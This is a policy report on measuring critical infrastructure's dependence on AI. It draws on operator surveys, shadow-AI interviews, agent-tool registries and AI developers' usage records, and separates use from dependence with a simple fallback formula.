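# Monitoring dependence on AI in critical infrastructure: usage data, structural indicators and quantitative scenarios

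## What it means for infrastructure to depend on AI

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a country's security, economy, health or safety. They include electricity, water, telecoms, transport, health care and payments. The companies and public bodies that operate them work under limits that most software users never face. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a review of AI security from Australia's science agency CSIRO, lists continuous operation, old equipment, short windows for testing and little tolerance for failure.

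Operators are now adding AI to work that ranges from searching documents to dosing chemicals. No authority can yet measure how much their services depend on it. Data are missing, and dependence also has to be defined carefully, because an operator can use AI all day and barely need it, or use it for one task and be unable to run without it.

### Older machine learning and newer general-purpose models

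Much of the AI in infrastructure is older than chatbots. Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, dates its use in energy systems back decades and treats large language models as the new part. In the older kind, an engineer trains a model on past data to do one job. Load forecasting predicts how much electricity customers will use in the coming hours or days. Fault detection flags a pump or transformer whose readings drift from normal. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, covers this kind of forecasting and systems that give control-room staff real-time recommendations.

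A general-purpose model can take on many tasks. Thapa and colleagues distinguish these models from narrow AI by their ability to adapt to context, reason across different kinds of information and use outside tools. An agent is software that takes actions towards a goal on its own.

Predictive machine learning and language models have tended to be used in different parts of an operator's systems. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or moves physical things, such as valves and breakers. Engineers commonly divide it into levels, from sensors at level 0, through controllers and supervisory systems, up to business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, places predictive machine learning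 mostly on levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly on levels 4 and 5.

A forecasting model that a utility trained on its own load data can fail at that utility alone, while a general-purpose model usually comes from an outside supplier with many other customers. A survey of "AI adoption" that covers only whether operators use AI will not distinguish between the two.

### Office tools, advice and automatic control

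AI enters an operator's work at three levels, which differ in how directly its output reaches the physical service.

At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, AI is an office tool. The plant's owner, PG&E, installed a generative AI system called Neutron Enterprise to help staff search technical reports and regulations, which run to millions of pages going back decades, according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). Business Insider (2026) reports that assembling the documentation needed to repair a certain valve would typically have taken about 180 days, but that a team of the same size could do it in 40 with Neutron. If the plant lost the tool, the reactors would keep running, but paperwork of this kind would again take months longer.

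TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and part of Germany, uses an AI tool called GridOptions to advise its control room on congestion. Congestion occurs when a power line has to carry more than it safely can. The tool searches for remedies up to 24 hours ahead, weighing grid security against the complexity of each plan. It then shows the operator several different plans with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and the operator chooses one and carries it out. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, call this arrangement AI-assisted full human control. They contrast it with joint decision-making, where person and machine can each act, and with full AI-based control, where the person only directs automated functions. They describe GridOptions as one of the first AI decision tools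 in any grid control room and say such deployments are still at an early stage.

The Hwaseong water treatment plant in South Korea is under fully automatic control. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), written by an engineer at K-water, the state water company that owns the plant, describes how it works. Software reads sensors in real time, and every one to five minutes its models recalculate settings for eight processes, including intake valves, chlorine and ozone doses, and filter schedules. For example, operators used to set the dose of coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together and sink, by hand after testing the water in a laboratory and comparing the result with a reference table. This took more than 30 minutes when the water changed suddenly. The software now sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, predicts the dose with a regression model, applies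 it and corrects it using later readings.

Shin's slides are K-water's own account, but the American Water Works Association, after a visit, also describes AI running the plant's major treatment processes, from inlet valves to filtration. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government reports that the plant has a capacity of 260,000 cubic metres a day and a staff of 25, with minimal human involvement in chemical dosing. K-water has extended the technology to 43 plants.

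Hwaseong uses modest, well-known types of model, such as random forests (which combine the outputs of many simple decision trees) and nearest-neighbour methods. The most capable kind of AI in the three cases is used at Diablo Canyon to find documents. A model's sophistication is therefore a poor guide to how much a service depends on it.

The levels also change over time. The US laboratory NREL presented its eGridGPT project as the first research effort to apply language models to decisions in a grid control room. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates reliability across much of the western US grid, then tried a language-model "co-pilot" for checking maintenance requests. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan) described that trial as a prototype whose suggestions would remain advisory. By the summer of 2026, a successor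 was in daily use. According to Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, agents now screen more than 500 next-day outage requests each night in under eight minutes. Khuhro is an executive at the company that built the system, which gives some reason to doubt his account of its benefits, but less reason to doubt that it is running.

### Use is not dependence

AI use is the share of an operator's tasks or decisions in which AI takes part. Dependence is the share of the service that would disappear if someone withdrew the AI. Between the two stands the fallback: the staff, skills, older systems or other suppliers that can carry a function when the AI is unavailable or wrong. A simple formula connects them:

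*service lost = share of work done with AI × (1 − share that fallback can cover)*

Two electricity utilities that both use AI for 60% of their dispatch decisions (which power plants run and how hard) would get the same score in a usage survey, but an AI outage could affect them differently. If the first has kept experienced dispatchers and its older software, and can cover 90% of the AI's work without it, it would lose 6% of the service (0.6 × 0.1). If the second has let people go and retired its old system, and can cover only 40%, it would lose 36% (0.6 × 0.6).

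Such a survey can even rank operators in the wrong order. A third utility that used AI for only 20% of its decisions but had no fallback would lose 20% of its service, more than three times as much as the first.

CAISO's outage reviews show why it is hard for outsiders to judge whether people could take over if AI failed. Human reviewers there have final authority over every request, but that doesn't show whether they could manage without the AI agents. Khuhro estimates that the reviews take roughly 40 hours of analyst time per outage day. If CAISO keeps enough analysts to do that work, a night without the agents is an inconvenience. If it someday sets staffing on the assumption that the agents do the first pass, the reviewers will still have final authority but will be much less able to do the work alone.

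The Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a page from a certification scheme for infrastructure projects, praises the plant's AI system because it "eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises". This is a benefit while the system works, but a failure of the models would do most harm when a flood fills the river with mud, and operators who no longer set chemical doses during floods get no practice at it. An outsider could not work out from the staff count or the savings K-water reports how much safe water the plant could produce with the models switched off.

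### What the formula leaves out

The formula simplifies by treating service as proportional to decisions, so losing 6% of dispatch decisions means losing 6% of the electricity. On a real grid, most missed decisions might have no effect, while one missed response to a congested line can start a chain of failures that ends in a blackout. If an office tool fails, the only effect on service may be a delay that appears weeks or months later.

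It also gives fallback a single value, although that value changes over time. Staff who can run a control room by hand for one shift may not be able to do it for a month, and a backup system that takes six hours to start provides no cover during those hours.

Greater use of AI today can also reduce fallback in a few years, even if nobody decides to reduce it. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. If the first utility's cover fell from 90% to 80%, its loss in an outage would double to 12%, but its measured AI use would still be 60%.

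The formula's most serious omission is probably AI that keeps running but produces wrong output. The formula assumes that the AI stops, everyone notices and the fallback takes over, but bad advice that looks plausible doesn't trigger the fallback. CISA cautions that where AI acts on equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. The agencies advise operators to set performance thresholds below which a plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues likewise require that fully automated systems be able to drop to lower levels of automation. Both measures help only if a person or another instrument can detect the bad output.

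For these reasons, the formula is a poor predictor of how large an outage would be, but it is useful for separating two quantities that a single adoption figure combines.

### When more than one operator fails

The discussion so far concerns one operator, whereas systemic risk is the risk that a failure disables a whole system or several sectors. The term comes from finance, and Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) trace how its meaning has shifted in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. Kaufman and Scott's definition, one of the most cited in finance, concerns breakdowns in an entire system rather than in its individual parts. The EU's AI Act instead ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes those capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Hacker and colleagues object that this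 threshold may miss smaller AI systems that sit deep inside critical infrastructure. Hwaseong's models are an example, since they set the chlorine dose but fall far below the threshold.

Failures can affect more than one operator in two ways. In a common-cause failure, several services fail together because they share a component, such as an AI model or a cloud region (a supplier's cluster of data centres). For example, if fifty water companies take their dosing settings from the same model, a faulty update from the supplier can disrupt dosing at all fifty at once, even if the companies' systems are not physically connected. In a cascade, a failure in one service causes failures in others that depend on it, as when a power cut stops water pumps and a hospital loses its water supply.

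Failures with a common cause and failures that spread from one system to another need different remedies. Buying from different suppliers protects against a common cause, and a diesel generator keeps a pump running when the power fails, but neither measure addresses the other problem. Using several suppliers may also offer less protection than it appears to, because, as Hacker and colleagues point out, separate models trained on similar data or built to similar designs can fail together. The two kinds of failure can also combine, when a shared fault knocks out several power companies at once and the blackout then spreads to everyone they supply.

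Shared failures can also reduce each operator's cover. The second utility's 40% cover may depend partly on a contractor that ten other utilities also plan to call. That figure holds if the utility fails alone, but it could be close to zero in a common-cause failure.

AI runs in data centres that need power, water and telecoms, so the dependencies run both ways, as *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) observes. A grid operator might rely on a cloud-hosted model to help restore power after a blackout, and find that the blackout has cut off the data centre or the connection to it. CISA's guidance tells operators to ask vendors whether a product can work on site or without a constant internet connection, which would break this circular dependence at one point. No one on the supply side has the same duty to check for such dependencies. The United States has not designated the AI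 sector as critical infrastructure, and *The Invisible Backbone*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the sector therefore lacks, among other things, the asset mapping that designation would bring.

### Three ways to measure it

Usage monitoring measures how much of operators' work involves AI, which is the first term in the formula. It draws on surveys, records from AI systems and compulsory registers.

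Structural indicators are repeated measurements of how a system is built. They include concentration (how many operators rely on the same few suppliers), substitutability (how quickly and at what cost an operator could replace an AI service) and autonomy (how far the AI acts without a person's approval). They show what would still work if the AI failed and which operators would likely fail together.

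Quantitative scenarios assume a future, such as one in which most utilities dispatch power through the same two models, and a failure within it. Analysts use them to estimate how much service people would lose, in which sectors and for how long.

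## What surveys and interviews with operators show

The most direct way to find out how much operators use AI is to ask them. Statistics offices regularly run large surveys on AI use, but these cover whole economies, so infrastructure operators supply only a small share of the answers. Researchers in Australia and Britain have questioned operators specifically, in more detail but with much smaller samples.

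### How the wording changes the answer

The main US source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The Bureau sends the questionnaire to a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, each of which gets it once every 12 weeks for a year (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). It asks whether the business used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. In the round that ended on 3 May 2026, 19.8% said yes (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). In the rounds from December 2025 to May 2026, between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months.

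Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". About 10% of firms said yes to that question in autumn 2025, and 17% said yes to the broader question that replaced it as soon as the Bureau introduced it. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the wording, since firms were now reporting AI in marketing, administration and finance, which the old question left out.

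The old question was more useful for infrastructure in one respect. Utilities produce power and clean water, so a yes suggested that AI was used somewhere near the service. With the new question, a utility can answer yes because someone in the billing department summarises emails with a chatbot. The new wording counts AI use more accurately but makes it harder to tell where a failure would cause harm.

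Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, coordinates a survey of enterprises with at least ten employees in 32 countries. The enterprises report whether they use any of eight listed technologies, including machine learning and speech recognition, for any business purpose. An energy or water company that uses AI only in its marketing therefore counts as an adopter, just like one that uses it to run pumps. The St. Louis Fed found that the share of European firms using AI for any purpose is, on average, five times the share using it in production.

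Survey results differ greatly depending on who is asked and how long a period the questions cover. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) keeps the narrow production wording but covers 12 months. *Firm Data on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) uses senior executives' answers to identical questions in four countries, and the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises the results. The Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026) covers executives in Texas. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) includes a survey of individuals about generative AI at work.

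| Survey | What counts as use | Who answered | When | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, old question | Producing goods or services, last two weeks | US businesses outside farming | Autumn 2025 | About 10% |
| BTOS, current question | Any business function, last two weeks | US businesses outside farming | To 3 May 2026 | 19.8% |
| Statistics Canada | Producing goods or services, last 12 months | 9,251 Canadian businesses | April–May 2026 | 19.2% |
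| Allen | Generative AI for work | US individuals | November 2025 | About 41% |
| Dallas Fed | Firm currently uses AI | 313 Texas executives | May 2026 | Two-thirds |
| Barrero and colleagues | Business uses AI | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | November 2025–January 2026 | 69% |

Some of this spread comes from how analysts weight the answers. In the winter of 2025–26, 18% of US firms were using AI if every firm counts equally, but the figure rises to 32% if firms are weighted by number of staff, as *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports. The St. Louis Fed says weighting is a large part of why some executive surveys find higher rates.

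Neither counting firms nor weighting them by staff suits infrastructure very well, because the number of people a service reaches matters more. Suppose a region has ten water companies, and only the largest, which supplies 90% of residents, uses AI. Counting firms gives an adoption rate of 10%. Weighting by staff would usually give a figure closer to 90%, but it can mislead because heavily automated plants such as Hwaseong need few staff.

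### Infrastructure in the sector figures

Official statistics group firms by industry, and those industries match critical infrastructure poorly. In the May 2026 BTOS figures, 39.7% of firms in the Information sector used AI, but that sector includes publishers and film studios as well as telecoms companies. The rate was 33.9% in Finance and Insurance, which combines the banks that process payments with insurance agents. Each firm counts equally in these rates, whether it is a one-office insurance agency or a national bank.

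The Census Bureau's commentary on the May figures highlights Information, Finance and Retail but does not mention electricity or water. A survey of businesses is also likely to miss most of the water systems that supply Americans, because local governments own them.

Small differences between sectors also mean little. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, puts the standard errors of BTOS sector rates at about 1 to 3 percentage points. With a standard error of 3 points, a measured rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 16%.

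Non-response could matter more. Only about 10% of businesses answered during the winter of 2025–26, when the Bureau added questions on AI. If firms that use AI were one and a half times as likely to answer as other firms, a true rate of 20% would appear as 27%. The bias in BTOS is probably smaller, because AI gives firms little reason to take part or refuse when most of the questions are about matters such as demand, prices and employment. Firms would have more reason to do so if the questionnaire were devoted to AI.

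Among Canadian businesses that used AI, the share with AI-based decision-making systems rose from 5.7% in 2025 to 13.7% in 2026. This share is a closer measure of dependence than a simple adoption rate. Because overall AI use also grew, the figures imply a rise from about 0.7% to 2.6% of all businesses. Statistics Canada plans to publish new statistics on the use, benefits and challenges of AI from 2027.

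*AI Adoption Research* (2026), a study by the UK government's technology department, DSIT, examines how far businesses have adopted AI, what helps or hinders them, and what effect they think it has had on measures such as revenue and productivity. Its stated aims do not include finding out what businesses would lose without AI.

### Britain's review of its electricity networks

In December 2025 the British government commissioned Lucy Yu, its AI Champion for Clean Energy, to review the opportunities for AI in electricity networks. Her *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026) drew on two surveys with about 80 responses in total, four roundtables and more than 40 interviews. One survey went to technology suppliers and research organisations, and the other to utilities and network companies.

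Respondents reported AI in grid control, maintenance, planning and electricity markets. Yu judges that AI is beginning to change how the system runs, but that its use remains "partial rather than systemic", with many promising tools still in trials. One reason is that a single company often bears the cost and risk of a tool that benefits the whole system. Yu also writes that letting AI carry out grid operations automatically is neither mature nor common anywhere in the world.

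The interim plan is useful for identifying where AI is used, but much less useful for measuring how widely. It does not give the percentage of network companies using AI in any of the four areas, and it combines their answers with those of suppliers, who have a reason to describe their products as already in use.

Yu's final review, *AI deployment in electricity networks* (2026), followed in September. Its recommendations include moving to AI-enabled operation and planning, and setting clear governance for increasing autonomy. Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026) reports an example from the review, in which the startup Open Climate Fix halved the errors in solar forecasts for Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO). This saves NESO £30 million a year on reserve, the power plants it pays to stand ready in case supply falls short.

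That example is more useful for judging dependence than the list of areas. If NESO went back to its earlier forecasts and could still buy enough reserve, it would presumably pay roughly that £30 million again and maintain supply. Customers would lose electricity only if reserve ran short, or if the forecast went badly wrong and nobody noticed in time. NESO's Grand Optimiser project aims to improve how the control room directs power plants and batteries. A fault there could leave staff much less time to react, but a survey would record both systems as AI in grid operation.

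### Shadow AI in Australian infrastructure

Employers' answers may leave out shadow AI, which is staff use of AI tools that their organisation has not approved. A gap between two BTOS figures may partly reflect such use. In the winter of 2025–26, 17.9% of US businesses reported using AI in a business function, while 22.6% reported that employees had used it for work tasks, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. However, the first question covers two weeks and the second six months, which may also explain some of the gap.

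*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), a CSIRO study, provides the best evidence from infrastructure. The team interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten of the organisations were in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications. Three had 100 employees or fewer, and two had more than 5,000.

The team recruited participants through government and industry networks. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered the informal AI use that participants had seen or suspected, the risks it posed and the organisation's response. Three researchers coded six interviews together to agree on a scheme, then coded the rest separately and compared their interpretations. They treated each organisation as one case.

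All but one of the 27 organisations reported shadow AI. The exception credited its early and comprehensive blocking of unapproved tools. One participant estimated that "close to 80 or 90%" of people used these tools, though this was an impression, not a count. Participants described shadow AI among operational staff, office workers, developers and managers. It often started before the organisation offered an approved tool, and it continued afterwards.

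Staff used AI mostly for ordinary office work, such as drafting reports, looking up regulations and summarising spreadsheets, along with some coding. Participants reported no unapproved agents and no shadow AI in safety-critical functions. The incidents they described mostly involved staff putting internal documents into public AI tools. One organisation's data-protection software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month, but participants generally considered the harm limited.

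This looks like widespread use with low dependence. If public chatbots became unavailable, reports would take longer to write, but the water supply would continue. AI use could also cause harm more slowly. One participant mentioned staff using AI tools to produce training materials. Mistakes in these materials could weaken the skills an operator relies on as a fallback, and without a record of where AI was used, the operator would struggle to trace the cause.

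The 26 reports of unapproved AI use are fairly strong evidence that it exists, because a manager has little to gain from inventing it. The absence of reported agents is weaker evidence that none are in use, because a manager may not know about an agent or may prefer not to mention it. Eighteen of the 32 participants were executives or senior managers, two worked in architecture or IT operations, and one worked in security and risk. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues chose senior people for their view of policy and controls, and acknowledge that this may under-represent what happens on the front line.

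Participants also said that their monitoring gave them only a partial view, and some thought that strict bans would do more to hide staff use of AI than to reduce it. The organisation that had observed no shadow AI may have none, or may be unable to detect it. Records held by AI developers could show some of the use that managers miss.

The finding on agents covers only unapproved ones, so it doesn't conflict with CAISO's official use of agents to screen outage requests. The team did not draw a random sample, so the figure of 26 out of 27 doesn't mean that 96% of Australian operators have shadow AI.

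CSIRO has also launched a national survey of critical infrastructure organisations in sectors including water, health, energy, communications, transport and banking. In its call for responses, *Have your say*, CSIRO asks senior leaders what advanced AI they have deployed or plan to deploy, how common shadow AI is, and how prepared they are for the risks. The call contains no results. A larger sample should show more accurately how common approved AI is in each sector, but the survey would again rely on what senior leaders know about.

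### Surveys by companies that sell AI

Vendors publish the most striking percentages on AI in utilities, but these deserve the least weight. IBM's *Utilities in the AI era* reports that more than two in five utility companies use AI in areas such as predictive maintenance and outage management, and that 94% of executives expect it to contribute significantly to revenue growth within three years. IBM sells AI to utilities and benefits if their executives believe that competitors are ahead. The revenue figure is also a forecast by people who may have just approved spending on AI.

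"Use" can also mean very little in such surveys. A utility that has tried a maintenance model on one substation could answer yes, and so could one that schedules all its repairs with such a model. Enlit, which runs trade events for the energy industry, reports a survey in which 96% of respondents called AI a strategic priority but only 4% said their company had a mature, well-funded programme. A reader could conclude that 4% of utilities have adopted AI or that over 40% have, depending on what counts as adoption.

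### What operators' answers leave out

Asking operators whether they use AI would leave most of their dependence unmeasured even if they all answered honestly, partly because a yes doesn't indicate how critical the AI is. Goldschlag contrasts a business whose workers need AI to make what it sells with one that has only automated customer service, and both count as users. The second kind of use is much more common across the US economy. Of the businesses that use AI, 52% apply it to sales and marketing, while Bonney and colleagues found that production and distribution were among the functions least likely to involve it. An overall adoption rate can't show whether utilities follow this pattern.

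Operators also buy software with AI built in. In the Australian interviews, participants described suppliers switching on AI features in approved products, sometimes with only a mention in small print, and changing the underlying model without notice. A manager at such an organisation could sincerely report no AI use and be wrong. Managers who think of AI as chatbots may also leave out older machine learning, such as load forecasting, because they see it as ordinary software. Surveys could miss more AI use as it becomes a normal component of industrial products.

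Adoption surveys also treat each operator separately, so their results do not show whether operators share a supplier and therefore risk a common-cause failure. Asking for the supplier's name would help, but the operator may not know whose model or cloud the supplier uses. In finance, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has approached the problem by surveying authorities.

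Loss of fallback is the hardest thing to find in these surveys. The closest official figures come from the extra BTOS questions. Among US businesses that used AI, 16.1% had used it to replace existing software or equipment and 10.1% to replace a task that an employee used to do, the NC Department of Commerce reports. Both kinds of replacement could reduce fallback, but a business may have kept its old system in working order or may still employ people who can do the task. Statistics offices could ask how long a business could run the function without AI. They could also ask when it last tried, because a business that has never tried can only guess how long it could manage.

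On 17 September 2026, New York's regulators opened an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports their concern that this use creates new risks for critical infrastructure. An audit could examine contracts, staffing plans and records of manual drills, which would show much more about whether utilities can operate without AI than a yes-or-no answer on a questionnaire.

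## What usage records from AI systems reveal

When an engineer at a water company sends a question to a cloud-hosted model, the company whose servers process it can log it, whether or not the engineer's employer approved the tool. These logs could therefore capture unapproved use (shadow AI) that managers may not know about, as well as official use.

### From a log entry to a published figure

Suppose an engineer asks an AI model why a pump keeps tripping. The model may answer directly, or it may first call a tool, a function that lets it read or change something outside the conversation, such as the pump's repair history. The provider logs the request and any tool call, then removes names and other identifying details. A second model labels the record with a task and sometimes a sector. The provider then groups records with similar labels, drops any group small enough to reveal a customer's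 identity, and publishes totals or percentages.

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use its Claude models. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude a set of questions about anonymised transcripts. The answers measure the complexity of the task, the skills involved, Claude's autonomy, Claude's success, and whether the purpose was work, education or personal. They do not cover what the user would have done without Claude.

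A classifier can only label what is in the text. If an engineer at a water utility describes a motor drawing too much current and never mentions water, the record looks the same as one from a factory.

Several companies may handle the engineer's question. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, distinguish the developer of a model, the host that runs it and the provider of the application. OpenAI does all three jobs for ChatGPT, whereas Microsoft hosts a model that the French company Mistral developed. Each party can see something different:

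| Party | What it can record | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Requests to models it hosts itself, and the account that sent them | Use of its models on other companies' servers; what customers do with the output |
| Cloud host | Volume of requests by customer and region; its own downtime | The purpose of requests, if customers expect privacy |
| Software vendor | Which operators use its product, and which features | Whether anyone acted on the answer |
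| Operator | Which decisions involved AI, who checked them and what happened next | The model or cloud behind a vendor's product; other operators' use |

These gaps are a particular problem when an operator buys AI inside another product. If a maintenance-software vendor supplies the pump assistant, the AI developer's customer is the vendor, so a count by customers' industry would record the engineer's question as use by a software company.

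### Counting the tools that agents can use

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has analysed the tools that developers publish for AI agents (Stein, 2026, *How are AI agents used?*). This approach doesn't require access to anyone's private logs. Many of the tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, for example to search a database or send an email.

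Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery and found 73,338 possible servers. He removed duplicates and GitHub entries that no user had starred, then used a language model to discard those that were only documentation or unrelated code. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

The same model sorted the tools into three types, following a scheme in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* by NIST, the US standards agency. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, such as a file or a bank balance. The model also assigned each tool to one of 12 broad areas of work and to a specific task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. People with degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing the model's answers. Their labels matched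 the model's 81% of the time for type and 74% of the time for area of work.

Stein rated consequence using an O\*NET survey in which workers report how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. Each occupation gets a score from 0 to 100, and Stein treated scores above 75 as high stakes. Most action tools belonged to medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. The score is crude because it describes the occupation, not the tool. A tool that reads the weather forecast for a grid dispatcher would get the same score as one that opens a circuit breaker. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations typically handle the less consequential parts of the job, for example processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions.

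Download counts from two software registries, which covered 3,854 of the servers, stood in for usage. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Over the full 16 months, action tools went from 27% of usage to 65%, mostly because developers adopted general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. (The AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, puts the starting share at 24%.)

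Downloads count installations, and an agent may call an installed tool thousands of times or never. Stein also had to count each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server offers one tool that reads files and three that edit them, installing it adds three uses of action tools, even if the agent only reads files. Thirteen servers account for 79% of downloads from one registry, so mislabelling a single popular server could shift the totals. The rise to 65% is good evidence that developers are giving agents more power to act, but weaker evidence of how often agents use that power.

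### Few public tools for infrastructure

Software and IT account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Energy and power systems account for 19 servers and 199 tools, or about 0.1% of all tools. Transport and logistics have 1,358 tools, health care has 1,642, and industrial and agricultural processes have 664. Each of these areas makes up less than 1% of downloads. Water and telecoms have no category of their own.

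The energy count is also so small that labelling errors could account for most of it. If the model had wrongly labelled one in every thousand software tools as energy, those errors would add about 120 tools, more than half the energy count.

These counts could be low even if utilities use agents widely. A utility that connects an agent to its control-room software has no reason to publish the connection and good security reasons not to. The agents that screen outage requests at CAISO could run every night without appearing in these counts. General-purpose tools can also obscure the sector in which an agent works. For example, an agent that uses a browser tool to click through a railway's scheduling system would count under software. The data would also exclude the models that set chemical doses at the Hwaseong water plant, because they are not language-model agents with MCP tools.

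Even a larger search of public directories misses companies' internal servers. *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), from Cohere, another AI developer, covers 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers, collected in May 2026. Cohere tested whether each tool could carry out a whole occupational task, a stricter standard than helping with one. Only 2.6% passed, and 419 of 923 US occupations had no tools at all. Most of the tools that matched an occupation were again for computing. Cohere acknowledges the missing internal servers and says its data measure supply, not adoption.

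Payments are the only kind of infrastructure where tool monitoring has given the authorities new information. The institute worked with the Bank of England to track servers that can make payments, and Stein reports that their number grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. He graded them by autonomy, from those that only display payment information, through those that pay via a service such as Stripe, to those that transfer money directly. Much of the growth was in cryptocurrency tools, which matters to financial regulators because such transfers are hard to reverse. However, this growth is weak evidence about the bank and card systems that most people use to buy food.

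Tool monitoring is also fast. A tool for Coinbase's cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, three months before the official version, while such wallets had still not come up in interviews with regulated companies when Stein wrote. He recommends using tool counts for early scanning, followed by interviews and usage data. An energy regulator could do the same. An increase from 19 energy servers to several hundred within a year would be a good reason to start asking utilities questions.

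### What AI developers publish

Developers can see how the models they host are used, including calls to private tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. Nearly half were for software engineering. The other areas it lists, each accounting for no more than a few per cent, are business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce. It does not list utilities, transport or industrial control.

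Claude rated each call for risk and autonomy on a scale of 1 to 10, and judged whether the action was reversible and whether a person was involved. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. A person seemed to be involved in 73% of calls, with lower involvement for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%). Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound, because Claude sometimes judged that a person was involved when none was.

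Anthropic can't tell whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether someone reviewed it later. If an agent screened a grid's outage requests and a person then approved each one in separate software, the API record might show an agent working alone.

The bigger problem for infrastructure is that Anthropic, to protect privacy, leaves out any group of actions that too few customers perform. If the minimum were 20 customers (a number chosen only for illustration) and 12 grid operators used Claude to decide which lines to take out of service, the report would omit that task even if those operators supplied electricity to a hundred million people. Few industries are as exposed to this rule, since a region usually has only one grid operator.

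The closest figures for infrastructure use come from older Anthropic data that Stein uses for comparison. In early 2025, about 1% of use on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, concerned energy and power systems, and about 2% concerned industrial and agricultural processes. These shares are based on the subject of a conversation, not the user's employer, so a student's question about solar panels could count towards energy.

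For the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) replaced its week-long samples with continuous sampling, which shows how use changes by the hour. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Similar data from grid companies could show whether staff use AI more during storms and heatwaves, when mistakes do the most harm. At present the data would be limited, because transport and other physical occupations are under-represented in Claude sessions.

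Anthropic also linked about 9,700 users' survey answers to samples of their sessions without exposing individual conversations. A developer could use this method to ask utility staff how long they could do a task without AI, and compare their answers with how often they use AI for it. That would come closer to measuring dependence than survey answers or usage records alone.

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* draws on de-identified records from its business customers. By June 2026, its agent Codex was producing 64% of the output tokens (the small pieces of text that models generate) across Codex and ChatGPT for these customers. The eight industries that OpenAI ranks by several measures of adoption include health care and finance but not utilities or transport. OpenAI concedes that tokens are an imperfect measure of value. They are a worse measure of dependence, because an agent's instruction to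 a dispatcher to open a breaker might take ten tokens, while a summary of the morning meeting takes several hundred.

OpenAI describes its Signals programme as an aggregated picture of how people use ChatGPT across the economy. Usage reports like this were not meant to show which services would fail without AI. Developers could fairly easily add a utilities category to their reports, but each report would still cover only one developer's models.

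### Linking the records

Stein and colleagues argue that governments should collect records from across the supply chain and connect them. They want to join data on which sectors use AI, how people use particular applications, and what harm follows. The data points they suggest include:

| Data point | Who would usually supply it | What it could show | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of requests by industry code | Model host | Over-reliance and market concentration in critical sectors | US Census Bureau surveys of AI use |
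| Minutes of downtime per month | Model host | Exposure to outages as reliance grows | UK monitoring of payment providers' uptime |
| Intended use of requests | Application developer | Which uses are common enough to need attention | US monitoring of drug use |
| Degree of tool use | Application developer | How far AI could act on its own | None, as it is specific to AI |
| Anonymised chat logs, with consent | Application developer | Over-reliance and failed safeguards | Payment data sent to the UK's statistics office |

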